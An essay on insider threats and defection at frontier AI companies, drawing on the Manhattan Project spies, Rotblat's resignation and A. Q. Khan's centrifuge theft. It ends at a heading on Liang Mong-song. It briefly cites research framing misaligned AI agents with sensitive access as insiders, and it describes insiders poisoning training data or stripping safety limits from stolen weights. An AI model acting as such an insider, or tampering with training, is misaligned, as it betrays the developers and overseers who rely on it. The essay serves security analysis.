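# Defection and Insider Threat Among the People Who Control Frontier AI

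## Who the insiders are and what they could take or change

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train frontier AI models, which are those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Some employees at each company can copy a model, change how it behaves, or explain to an outsider how it was built. Insider threat is the danger that such people will use their access to do harm, whether or not they act for a foreign government, a competitor or a cause. Nuclear laboratories and intelligence services have dealt with this problem for generations, but AI companies are newer to it, and many of their researchers come from a culture of open discussion.

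*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who "has or had authorized access to or knowledge of" an organisation's resources, meaning its people, premises, information, equipment, networks and systems. This includes contractors, repair workers with badges, and researchers who left last year. The National Insider Threat Task Force, a US government body, uses a narrower definition, which appears in CISA's *Insider Threat Mitigation* and covers only people who have access now. The difference matters for AI because former researchers still remember what they learned on the job after their passwords stop working.

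CISA defines insider threat as the threat that an insider will use their access to do harm, "wittingly or unwittingly". This includes an engineer who mistypes an email address and sends a confidential design to a competitor. Leaving intent out of the definition makes sense because the competitor gets the design either way, and the company can rarely know its employees' intentions in advance. Some people who do serious damage also believe they are doing right. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) point out that the official definitions cover these people too, and argue that AI agents with access to sensitive systems are a new kind of insider.

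*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on what personnel security can teach people who work with AI, defines "insider" more narrowly than CISA does, as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. Under CISA's definition, every employee is an insider, and nearly all of them are harmless. The paper's definition is closer to ordinary speech, but it fits poorly with the paper's own list of ways in which insiders differ. That list begins with whether the person acted deliberately or unwittingly, and it is hard to betray someone by accident. CISA's definition is also the better starting point for measuring a company's exposure, since it begins with a count of who has access.

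Martin and Mercer classify insiders by whether an outsider directs them, how well they hide, how much access they have, and when they turned. Most known insiders turned after joining, and a background check at hiring cannot detect a decision someone makes years later. Known cases include only insiders who were caught, however, so the count may well miss the more skilled infiltrators. Martin and Mercer judge that insiders can do the most harm when a capable outside party, such as a hostile state, recruits and directs them.

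Defection is a narrower term, meaning an insider's switch to serving another state, company or cause against the employer's interest. Carelessness and lawful changes of job are not defection.

### What one person could take, change or use

A frontier AI company's assets include files, ideas in people's heads, and powers that people have only while using the company's systems.

| What the company holds | Can one person copy it? | Can one person carry it in memory? | Does using it require access on the spot? |
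|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, as a file | No | No, a copy runs on any large enough set of computers |
| Training code | Yes | Only the ideas in it | No |
| Training methods | Yes, where somebody wrote them down | Often | No |
| Alignment know-how | In part: tests, data, notes | In part: practised judgement | No |
| Plans | Yes | Yes | No |
| Authority to alter, release or use a model | No | No | Yes |

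Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes them as parameters that "encode the core intelligence of an AI". Nobody can memorise them, but anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model and retrain it to drop its safety limits. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares stealing weights with stealing methods. Stolen weights are useful at once, without further research. A stolen method doesn't give the thief a model, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief also has the computers, data and engineers to apply it. The gain can be large, since between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

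A custom training system may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, while a tuning trick may fit into a few sentences. Participants in a workshop that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held in 2025 thought that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The researchers found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect. Their evidence is the judgement of 20 experts and a literature search, not a count of incidents.

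Alignment know-how is knowledge of how to make a model behave as its developers intend and how to check that it does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who obtained the technique before it was published would not have gained a model, but would have become much better at making any later model usable and well behaved. Some of this know-how is in code and test sets. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people gain from practice and documents do not fully convey, such as a sense for when a reassuring test result is wrong.

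When a researcher leaves with years of unwritten experience, the company may lose that knowledge, whereas a thief who copies a weight file leaves the original in place. The spread of alignment know-how is also not obviously bad for the world, since a rival that learns to control its models better may become safer as well as stronger. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave open the wider question of whether the spread of broad improvements helps or harms society.

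Plans include research priorities, release dates and the layout of the company's own defences. They are easy to remember, but most become outdated.

An insider with the authority to alter, release or use a model can do harm without taking anything out of the company. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a person could poison the data or tests from which the next generation of models learns, or corrupt the training code. The damage could compound from one generation to the next without anybody noticing. The insider could also use the model directly. Companies run their newest models internally for weeks or months before release, and some staff work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, in internal use from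 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. An employee with that sort of access could attempt a large cyberattack.

### Five acts and their standing in law

News coverage and company statements often fail to distinguish between five things an insider might do: spy for a state, steal for a rival or a start-up, leak or blow the whistle, tamper, and change jobs. US law treats them very differently. The main statute is the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which protects trade secrets, meaning information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. The requirement to take reasonable measures gives a company a legal reason, as well as a security reason, to restrict access. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) describes a case in which an appeals court held that a company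 does not have to keep its own staff from knowing what they need for their work.

Spying for a state carries the heaviest penalty. The U.S. Code's *§1831. Economic espionage* (2021) allows up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million for anyone who knowingly takes, copies, communicates, alters or destroys a trade secret, intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government or its agents. Prosecutors need not show that the person wanted to harm the company, and the benefit can be strategic rather than financial. Benefit to a foreign company counts only if a foreign state controls the company or the company acts as that state's agent.

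When no foreign state benefits, the crime is theft of trade secrets, which carries a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. It covers employees who take files to a competitor and those who use them to found a start-up, since the thief can be the person who profits. Prosecutors must prove that the thief intended someone other than the owner to benefit economically and knew that the theft would harm the owner. For both crimes, a failed attempt carries the same maximum sentence as a successful theft.

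Because of that requirement of economic gain, someone who gives confidential documents to a journalist out of conscience or spite, without intending anyone to profit, has not committed trade secret theft, as the Congressional Research Service reads the law. The leaker has very probably broken a confidentiality agreement, and may face other charges if the material is classified. Whistleblowing means disclosing suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, and it is a legal right when done through certain channels. Security planners also have a reason to support it, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list whistleblower reporting and protection among the basic measures against insider threats.

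Insiders can also tamper with systems without taking anything. CISA classes this as sabotage, which includes deleting code to prevent normal operations. The two trade secret crimes cover altering and destroying secrets, but only under the same conditions about who benefits. An employee who ruined a training run out of anger, and not to benefit anyone, would probably fall outside both, and prosecutors would turn to computer-crime law instead. In any case, the company could dismiss and sue the employee.

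People have a right to change jobs. In the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 1127*, the government accepts that it cannot prosecute people merely because they saw trade secrets at an old employer, or because they use the general knowledge and skill they gained there. In civil cases, under *18 U.S.C. § 1836. Civil proceedings*, a judge may not bar a person from taking a job to protect a trade secret, and may attach conditions to the job only on evidence of threatened misuse, "not merely on the information the person knows". Some courts have nevertheless blocked moves on a theory of "inevitable disclosure", under which the new job would force the employee to draw on the old employer's secrets. According to ACC Docket's *How Employers Can Stop Trade Secret Misuse Before It Happens*, courts have not uniformly accepted the theory, and the federal statute seems to forbid it. A move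 can still breach a valid non-compete clause or another contract term.

Much AI know-how falls among the hard cases between a lawful job move and theft. The Justice Department has argued that memorising a trade secret and using it elsewhere can be a crime, just as downloading it can. But it also advises prosecutors that physical evidence of copying helps, because a defendant with only memories can answer that "great minds think alike". An AI company can therefore expect much more help from the courts over a stolen weight file than over a researcher who remembers which experiments failed.

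### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues organise the defence against insiders around means, motive and opportunity, a framework borrowed from criminal investigation. An insider needs the means to cause harm, a motive for causing it, and an opportunity to do so undetected, so a defender can prevent the harm by removing any one of them.

Means are the hardest to remove, because the company hires people for their skill. A person who can maintain a system for training models can usually work out how to damage it. But the company can control how much its own models add to that skill. Delaney and colleagues recommend testing whether an internal model helps more than public models do with, for example, biological weapons, and whether it refuses harmful requests from authorised staff. They expect that, as models improve, any argument that relies on insiders lacking the means will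 weaken.

A company can look for motive by vetting applicants, keeping records of security violations and noticing when an employee is in trouble. It can also avoid creating grievances. According to CISA, many insiders want to "get even" over a missed promotion or bonus, or over dismissal. The agency revised its guide for employers on 9 September 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports new material on departures that go badly. But Delaney and colleagues concede that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk, and that foreign agents in particular are difficult to catch.

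An insider's opportunity depends on what they can access, who is watching, and whether sensitive actions need a second person's approval. A company can change all of this without knowing what its employees intend, and it can test the result by asking a trusted employee to try to steal something. Some companies would do poorly on such tests. Delaney and colleagues cite Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company said its security standard at the time could not handle sophisticated insiders.

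### Why the number of people matters

A simple model shows how exposure grows with headcount. Suppose each of n people defects in a given year with probability p, and that each decides independently of the others. One person stays loyal with probability 1 − p. All n stay loyal with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one defection is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Nobody knows p, the chance that a given person defects in a given year, for AI companies. If it were 0.1%, an invented figure, the chance of at least one defection in a year would be about 4.9% among 50 people and about 63% among 1,000. The chance also grows with time, reaching about 39% for the group of 50 over ten years.

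The formula also allows a company to compare screening with access limits. While p is small, the result depends almost entirely on the product of n and p. Cutting the number of people with access from 1,000 to 50 lowers the yearly risk from 63% to 4.9%. To achieve the same reduction through better screening alone, a company would have to lower p twentyfold, to one in 20,000. Halving p would still leave a risk of about 39%.

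The model leaves out recruitment. A foreign intelligence service looks for the people with the best access and the most debts or resentments, rather than waiting for a random employee to turn. It can approach them one after another and needs only one to agree. It can also train a candidate and help that person get hired. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ranked this kind of human intelligence work as the most pressing threat to AI methods. For anyone an adversary has targeted, p may be far above the average.

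Shared grievances break the assumption that people defect independently. If nobody at a company of 1,000 would defect in nine years out of ten, but each person had a 1% chance of defecting in the tenth, after a bitter dispute, the average would still be 0.1% a year. The chance of at least one defection in a randomly chosen year would be about 10%, rather than 63% under independence, but the bad year would produce about ten defectors on average. This weakens any safeguard that requires two people to approve a sensitive act, because the chance that both members of a given pair defect is ten times as high as it would be if people defected independently.

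Access is also unequal. A company with 1,000 employees may have 30 who can copy the weights, 200 who can retrain a model and several hundred who can only send it questions (these figures are also invented). A single n for the whole company describes none of these groups. Delaney and colleagues therefore ask companies to give regulators approximate counts of staff at each tier of access, with a separate count for versions that have reduced safety filters. Such counts work best for weights, where n is the number of people who can reach the file today and the company can lower it the same day. For a method short enough to explain in a conversation, n includes everyone who ever learned it, including former employees.

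## Los Alamos: Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and the bomb design

The best-documented case of insiders giving away a decisive technology comes from the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme with British and Canadian partners that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Fences and military police guarded its weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, and censors read the mail. Two physicists there, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, nevertheless gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, and neither knew about the other.

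A uranium bomb can work like a gun, by firing one piece of uranium into another. A gun is too slow for plutonium, whose atoms sometimes split on their own and release neutrons that would start the chain reaction too early. Los Alamos therefore turned to implosion, in which shaped blocks of ordinary explosive, called lenses, squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. If the squeeze is uneven, the plutonium blows apart and the bomb fails.

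### Two volunteers

Klaus Fuchs, a German theoretical physicist and communist, fled to Britain in 1933. According to *Klaus Fuchs*, a history by MI5, Britain's domestic security service, he joined the British bomb project in 1941 and offered its secrets to the Soviets late that year through an exiled German communist. From 1942 he met Ursula Beurton, a Soviet military intelligence officer, in the town of Banbury.

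Britain sent Klaus Fuchs to the United States in 1943. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a US congressional staff study, traces his posts there. In New York he worked on gaseous diffusion, a way of separating the uranium that can fuel a bomb from the much more common kind that cannot. He was one of three Britons with access to every part of that work. He moved to Los Alamos in August 1944, helped make the first bombs, and stayed until June 1946. He passed written data to Harry Gold, an American courier, in New York, Boston and Santa Fe. Back in Britain he became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, the national atomic laboratory, and continued spying.

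Theodore Hall was an 18-year-old Harvard student when the project hired him. He reached Los Alamos in January 1944 and worked on implosion. In October, while on leave in New York for his nineteenth birthday, he and his former roommate Saville Sax went looking for a Soviet agent, according to The Nation's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal* (2022). The agents they found doubted him until he showed them what he knew. Late that year he gave Sax a written description of the implosion principle, and Sax carried it to a Soviet officer in New York. *Bombshell* (1997), by the journalists Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel, holds that this description reached the Soviets before anything on implosion from Fuchs did.

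Two other insiders at Los Alamos spied for the Soviet Union: David Greenglass, an army machinist who made moulds for the lenses, and Oscar Seborer, an engineer whose role became public only in 2019.

Fuchs said later that the Soviets, then allies against Germany, had a right to know about the bomb. In a written statement that appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke 'Monopoly' in 1944* (1997), Hall said he had worried about an American monopoly of atomic weapons if a depression followed the war. The historian Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, distrusts Hall's account because a man in his seventies can describe a balance of power more easily than a teenager could have in 1944. He suspects that ego played a large part. Whatever their motives, both men went to the Soviets themselves, so neither case fits the picture of a foreign service hunting for a weak employee.

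### What the vetting knew and missed

British officials had known about Fuchs's politics since he arrived in the country. Kassimeris and Price (2023), in *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’*, found that he got his clearance despite MI5's concerns, after Rudolf Peierls, the refugee physicist who had recruited him, vouched for him. Many other scientists with similar views got wartime clearances that the government would have refused them in peacetime. Fuchs's politics were a real warning sign, but plenty of people who never betrayed anything shared them, and a rule strict enough to keep him out would have kept them out too.

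Britain certified that Fuchs could be trusted, and the Manhattan Project accepted this "without further inquiry", according to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team, described how thin such assurances could be in a 1989 interview (*Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History). In 1943 a policeman came to his lodgings to process an application for British citizenship that he had never made. Rotblat's superior, James Chadwick, explained that the Americans would take only British subjects, because they assumed that MI5 investigated people before naturalising them. Britain was now granting citizenship to meet this condition. Rotblat refused it, and the Americans let him in anyway. He believed that Fuchs and Peierls had become citizens in the same rush, but he must have been wrong about Peierls, who had naturalised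 in 1940.

Hall posed the opposite problem, since an 18-year-old has little past to investigate. Yet according to the Kirkus review of *Bombshell*, his sympathy for the Soviet Union was obvious, and he still passed his security check without trouble.

Fuchs also survived a second investigation. In late 1946 Henry Arnold, the security officer at Harwell, told MI5 that he had doubts about Fuchs, and MI5 watched him for several months from January 1947. Arnold was right, but MI5 found nothing because Fuchs had temporarily broken off contact with his Soviet handlers. A few months of surveillance can only catch a spy who is active at the time. In the spring of 1948 Harwell dismissed three junior researchers for communist connections, while Fuchs kept his post.

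### Groves, Oppenheimer and the weekly colloquium

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, relied on compartmentation, which means giving each person only the information their task requires. Scientists at Columbia or Chicago knew only their own part of the work, and production workers did not know what their plants were for. Groves wanted the same rule inside Los Alamos, and the laboratory's deputy director, Edward Condon, resigned over it in April 1943. Seidel's *Here's your damned organization chart*, a history of the laboratory's early months, quotes Condon telling the director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, that the policy meant doing a very difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back".

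In May Oppenheimer set up a weekly technical colloquium for the staff, which was the physicist Hans Bethe's idea. Groves objected that it was a major security hazard. Oppenheimer replied that people who understood the project would better understand why they had to keep it secret. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, they compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. Groves also banned talk of production schedules and of engineering details from other sites, although Los Alamos badly needed some of that information.

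The argument that openness sped up the work rests mainly on implosion. Making the lenses took knowledge of explosives, fluid flow and nuclear physics, and few people had all three. Rotblat recalled fortnightly meetings of group leaders at which George Kistiakowsky, the explosives expert, presented a problem and Oppenheimer summed it up so clearly that a nuclear physicist could follow it. The laboratory designed and built its bombs in less than three years. No closed laboratory worked on the same problem for comparison, so the evidence is largely the word of scientists who already disliked compartmentation. But Groves had no such bias, and he let the colloquium continue for the sake of morale and unity.

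It is less clear that the colloquium caused the leaks. Fuchs learned about gaseous diffusion in New York, on the compartmented side of the project, because his job there covered the whole subject. He then moved to a second compartment and learned its work too. Greenglass, a machinist, could not attend the colloquium, yet he testified to collecting information far beyond his duties. Hall ran experiments on implosion, so even a strict need-to-know rule would have left him with the central idea. Tighter rules would probably have limited what Hall and Greenglass could pass on, but they would have made less difference to Fuchs, who did the most damage.

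### How much time the Soviet Union saved

For several years, stolen information alone did little to advance a Soviet bomb. In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London supplied a secret British report which concluded that a bomb was feasible, but the Soviet government did not act on it. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview*, recorded in 2018, the historian attributes this to the German advance on Moscow and to the suspicions of Lavrentiy Beria, who controlled the secret police and feared a trap because his British agents' reports seemed too good. A small research project began in late 1942 under the physicist Igor Kurchatov. Stalin turned it into a crash programme only after Hiroshima had shown the whole world that the bomb worked.

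The material from Los Alamos mattered most where Soviet physicists could not make their own measurements. They had no plutonium samples, and learned from Fuchs that its spontaneous fission would be a problem. He also supplied a detailed description of the bomb, including a sketch with dimensions. Yulii Khariton, who headed the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American design because they were under pressure to build a bomb quickly. They tested the copy on 29 August 1949.

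Most estimates of the time the Soviets saved fall between one and three years. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, put the gain from Fuchs at one to two years in an interview summarised in *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a newspaper report of November 1950. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated at least 18 months. It reasoned that if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviets knew by the end of 1945, the American project would have been at least that far ahead. The comparison is rough because the two countries faced different shortages. The committee's estimate also included Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who fled to the Soviet Union in 1950 and may have passed nothing before then, but it left out Hall.

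Holloway studied the Soviet side through interviews and archives. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of his book, reports that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. Its physicists were already strong, and two of them had calculated the critical mass for a bomb by 1941. Albright and Kunstel give a higher estimate, that Fuchs and Hall together saved the Soviets two to five years. In a memorandum of December 1947, the CIA doubted that the Soviets could build a bomb before 1953. The gap between that forecast and the 1949 test is weak evidence for the higher estimate, because it also reflects how little American analysts knew about the Soviet programme.

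Uranium makes all these figures harder to interpret. In August 1945 the Soviet leaders did not know where they would find enough of it. A team searching occupied Germany that year found a hundred tons of uranium oxide, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Some estimates credit all the spying with saving no more time than that. Large deposits were found in eastern Germany in 1946, and by 1951 the programme employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium. Kurchatov had first promised a bomb for 1947, but the date slipped repeatedly, and problems shut down the first plutonium production reactor for a year.

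If the plutonium would not have been ready before 1949 in any case, the stolen design sped up the Soviet bomb only to the extent that Soviet designers would otherwise have needed longer than that to produce their own. Fuchs also passed on the theory of gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium, but the Soviet Union produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951 because running a diffusion plant also takes practical skill that documents cannot convey.

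For AI companies, the stolen bomb design is a better parallel for a stolen training method than for stolen model weights, because Kurchatov still had to find the uranium and build the plants.

### Two sources and a check

Beria had worried from the start that the Americans and British were feeding him false reports to make the Soviet Union waste money. A second, unconnected source eases that worry. Suppose he put the chance that any one informant was a plant at 20%, an invented figure. He would trust a single report with 80% confidence. If two informants agree, either both are genuine, with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, or both are plants telling the same story, with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The chance that the shared report is genuine is then

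0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 94%

Fuchs and Hall came to the Soviets separately and used different couriers, so the agreement between their reports was some evidence that the information was genuine. If one American deception officer had controlled both informants, their agreement would have proved nothing. The Department of Energy describes Hall's material as an important supplement to Fuchs's and a confirmation of it.

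Kurchatov also checked the intelligence by having his own scientists repeat the work. He could not tell most of them about the spying, so he suggested promising lines of research and let them find the answers. Some believed a second Soviet team was working on the same problems, and Kurchatov gained a reputation for remarkable intuition. Wellerstein thinks the repetition makes it very hard to say how much time the spies saved. The intelligence did spare the Soviets some dead ends, and Kurchatov himself wrote that it let them bypass many laborious stages.

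The second informant was probably most useful early on, when there was no plutonium to test. A company that stole a training method could try it on a small model within days, so it would have much less need for a second thief to confirm it.

### Rotblat leaves

Joseph Rotblat shared Hall's worries but acted on them differently. He had joined the project because he feared a German bomb. Rotblat recalled in *Rotblat Account* that Groves remarked at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat felt that this betrayed an ally whose soldiers were dying by the thousand every day. When it became clear late that year that Germany had given up its bomb project, he asked to go home.

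The chief of intelligence at Los Alamos responded with a thick file accusing Rotblat of being a spy who planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had met someone in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission but against a security rule, for reasons unconnected with the project, but the rest of the file was false. The agents had given dates for the conversations they reported, which made them easy to disprove, and the intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless. He still forbade Rotblat to tell colleagues why he was leaving. The official explanation was that Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland.

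Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944 and leaked nothing. He went into medical physics, campaigned against nuclear weapons for the rest of his life, and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. According to Holdren, in *Retrospective*, he was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. Others who had joined because of the German threat told Rotblat that they stayed out of curiosity, to shorten the war with Japan, or because they feared for their careers. The security staff had built a case against Rotblat, who objected openly and asked permission to leave, while Fuchs and Hall carried on with their work. By silencing him, they also kept his objection from colleagues who might have shared it. This did not improve secrecy, because his reasons contained nothing about how to build a bomb.

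### How the spies came to light

Groves's security force monitored phones and opened mail but caught no spies at Los Alamos. Fuchs's and Hall's colleagues didn't expose them either. Fuchs's arrest astonished the people who had worked beside him. He told his interrogator that he had divided his mind into two compartments, one for friendship and one for spying, and called this a "controlled schizophrenia". Hall told Roy Glauber, a former Harvard roommate who had come to Los Alamos with him, that he had met a Soviet agent. Glauber kept quiet, and when the FBI asked him about it in 1966 he denied knowing anything.

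Venona, a secret American and British effort to read wartime Soviet cables, exposed both men. The cipher should have been unbreakable, but Soviet staff had issued some pages of single-use key twice. By 1949 the decoded messages showed that a member of the British team had passed documents to the Soviets in 1944, and MI5 narrowed the suspects to Fuchs and Peierls, who was innocent. MI5 tapped their telephones and opened their post but found nothing incriminating on Fuchs.

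The cables identified Fuchs, but using them in court would have revealed the codebreaking, so MI5 needed a confession. Its interrogator, William Skardon, spent months winning Fuchs's confidence, and in January 1950 Fuchs told him much of what he had done. According to the National Archives in London, which hold the MI5 files, the conviction rested solely on that confession. The trial on 1 March took an hour and a half, and Fuchs received 14 years, the maximum sentence. His description of his courier led the FBI to Harry Gold, who had also carried material for Greenglass and led the FBI to him. After his release, Fuchs moved to East Germany.

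Innocent people also came under suspicion. Peierls's wife, Genia, wrote to Fuchs in prison that even friends would now suspect other scientists, "because if you could, why not they". MI5 watched Fuchs's closest colleagues for years, and some scientists lost access to classified work. Britain introduced positive vetting, a more intrusive check on people in atomic research.

The FBI had identified Hall from the cables too. Its agents questioned him and Sax for three hours in March 1951, and Hall denied everything. He had not used Gold as his courier, so Gold's testimony was no help against him, and the bureau dropped the active investigation early the next year. Hall's older brother Edward was a leading rocket engineer in the US Air Force, which promoted him soon after the FBI interviewed him about Theodore. The Nation suggests that the Air Force discouraged Theodore's arrest to protect its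 missile programme. It also points out that the Soviets already knew about the codebreaking from a spy of their own, so keeping it secret was a weak reason not to arrest him. Edward's promotions are suggestive, but the magazine found no order to stop the case, and the lack of a confession or a usable witness is enough to explain why Fuchs went to prison and Hall did not. Hall moved to Cambridge in 1962 and worked there as a biophysicist. The public learned about him in 1995, when the US government released the cables, and he died four years later without being charged.

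## Know-how carried to a rival: A. Q. Khan and Liang Mong-song

Klaus Fuchs sent papers to Moscow but never worked on the Soviet bomb himself. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, and Liang Mong-song, a Taiwanese chip engineer, took jobs where they could use what they knew, so their new employers got years of experience along with any documents. Khan left the Netherlands in 1975 and built Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant. Liang left the chipmaker TSMC in 2009 and later led technology development at two of its rivals.

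### Khan's access in the Netherlands

Khan worked on gas centrifuges, tubes that spin uranium gas at high speed to separate the rare uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. Uranium that is 3 or 4 per cent uranium-235 can fuel a power station, and at 80 to 90 per cent it can be used in a compact bomb. URENCO, a consortium of British, Dutch and German companies, wanted enriched uranium for power stations. In May 1972 Khan joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that did research for URENCO's Dutch partner.

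Under URENCO's rules, nobody from outside the three partner countries could see its secrets unless a joint committee of their governments agreed. According to Albright's *Peddling Peril*, FDO bypassed the committee. The firm estimated that a metallurgist would see only low-level material, so it never submitted an application, and it told security officers that Khan wanted to settle in the West. The Dutch security service, the BVD, investigated him and found nothing suspicious. His clearance covered low-level Dutch information but no British or German designs.

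*A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) records that within a week Khan was visiting the enrichment plant at Almelo, without clearance but with his employers' consent. His colleagues liked him and relied on his knowledge of materials. In late 1974 the Dutch partner needed someone to translate German centrifuge designs, and Khan, who spoke both languages, spent 16 days unsupervised with the designs. He also took documents home, and FDO allowed his wife, who had no clearance, to translate some of them.

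*Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the affair, attributes Khan's work on secret documents to a misunderstanding about his clearance. The file also contains evidence of a wider fault, in that officials assumed anyone with a clearance could see material useful to a weapons programme, although the vetting was not meant to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons.

India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. That September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his help, and the two met in December. Dutch investigators judged in 1979 that Pakistan had probably not planted him at FDO, though some URENCO officials suspected that Pakistan had recruited him soon after he started there. If the investigators were right, Khan turned about two years after his background check, which fits Martin and Mercer's finding that most known insiders turn after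 joining.

Outside suppliers raised the alarm. In August 1975 a Pakistani diplomat asked one of them for a power converter that a Dutch company had developed specially for URENCO. That autumn a French firm received an order containing details from a report by URENCO's Dutch partner. FDO moved Khan to less sensitive work in October. The BVD followed him but found no clear evidence of spying, because he knew by then that people were watching him. On 15 December he took his family to Pakistan "on holiday" and did not come back. FDO sent him a friendly reference. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister, had seen him as a commercial threat, and the government neither investigated what he had taken nor warned Britain and Germany.

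### Veerman's warnings

Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, had reason to be suspicious months before Khan left. In mid-1975 Khan asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. The Dutch Interior Ministry's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), an inquiry into whether the state had wronged him, uses surviving records to date his warnings. In 1975 he twice phoned the parent company anonymously and told a director's secretary about a foreign colleague, though the ministry could not establish whether he named Khan. In 1976 he spoke to his supervisor, but only in general terms because the supervisor got on well with Khan. In September 1976, nine months after Khan had left, he gave the directors a full account with a BVD officer present.

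The company therefore ignored two vague warnings while it could still have stopped Khan. The detailed warning came too late to stop him, but he was still asking former colleagues for help. In mid-1977 Khan wrote to Veerman for photographs of secret equipment, and Veerman showed the letter to FDO's management. According to the BVD's notes, Veerman said that a manager had told him it would be better to burn it. That October FDO applied for permission to dismiss Veerman, citing a lack of work, and he lost his job in July 1978. The interior minister, Ollongren (2020), told parliament that the Dutch whistleblower authority had found that year that Veerman's reports had probably caused his dismissal.

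Veerman, who died in 2021, recalled about thirty interviews with the BVD and the police, while the BVD's files record three that it conducted itself. The ministry had a reason to stress such discrepancies because it was answering a complaint against the government, but the whistleblower authority also dated Veerman's detailed report to September 1976. An employee whose supervisor is on good terms with the suspect needs someone else to report to, and needs to know that reporting will not get them fired.

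### From blueprints to a bomb

Khan left with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. The suppliers may have mattered as much as the drawings, because Pakistani industry could not make the parts. Khan later wrote that the project would otherwise have ended "at the very early stages". Even skilled machinists spoiled many of the bellows, the flexible sections that keep a long centrifuge from breaking as it speeds up. Before leaving, Khan had asked a Dutch steel company whether it could make the tubes for the bellows.

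Khan did not think the papers were enough either. In January 1976 he asked Veerman for the home address of a colleague who was an expert in mass-producing centrifuge parts. Veerman refused, but Khan reached the colleague anyway.

Pakistan enriched uranium for the first time on 4 April 1978, less than two and a half years after Khan left Amsterdam and about three and a half years after he translated the German designs. By the mid-1980s it had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon. It first tested bombs on 28 and 30 May 1998, more than 22 years after his departure. The test dates are a poor measure of how long the work took, because Pakistan was responding to Indian tests earlier that month. Khan did not work alone. Pakistan's atomic energy commission ran a weapons programme that competed with his laboratory's, and China reportedly supplied a bomb design. It is unclear which stolen papers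 mattered most. Laufer traces Pakistan's first centrifuge to a German design, while Albright traces it to a Dutch one that was easier to build.

Dutch prosecutors tried Khan for much less than he had done. An official working group could not establish beyond doubt that he had deliberately taken secret data or passed it on, according to Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch website on nuclear history. The trial concerned two letters in which he asked a former colleague for centrifuge details, according to the campaign group Stop Wapenhandel. An Amsterdam court convicted him in his absence in 1983 and sentenced him to four years in prison. In 1985 an appeal court overturned the conviction because he had never received a proper summons. Prosecutors gave up because they could not serve a summons in Pakistan or recover the documents.

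By then Khan was beginning to export centrifuge technology. In Laufer's chronology, much of which rests on suspicion and later confessions, sales to Iran began in the late 1980s and reached more than 2,000 centrifuge parts and sub-assemblies by 1995. Starting in 1997, Libya received 20 complete centrifuges and parts for 200 more, then ordered parts for another 10,000. Khan reportedly earned over $100 million from Libya alone. Transfers to North Korea probably began around 1997, but little about them is certain. In February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him.

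Some Iranian scientists probably trained in Pakistan, so Khan's network may have sold skill as well as hardware. Libya tried to buy almost everything ready-made, including drawings of a nuclear weapon. When it gave up its programme in December 2003, it still had no working enrichment plant.

### Liang's move to Samsung and then SMIC

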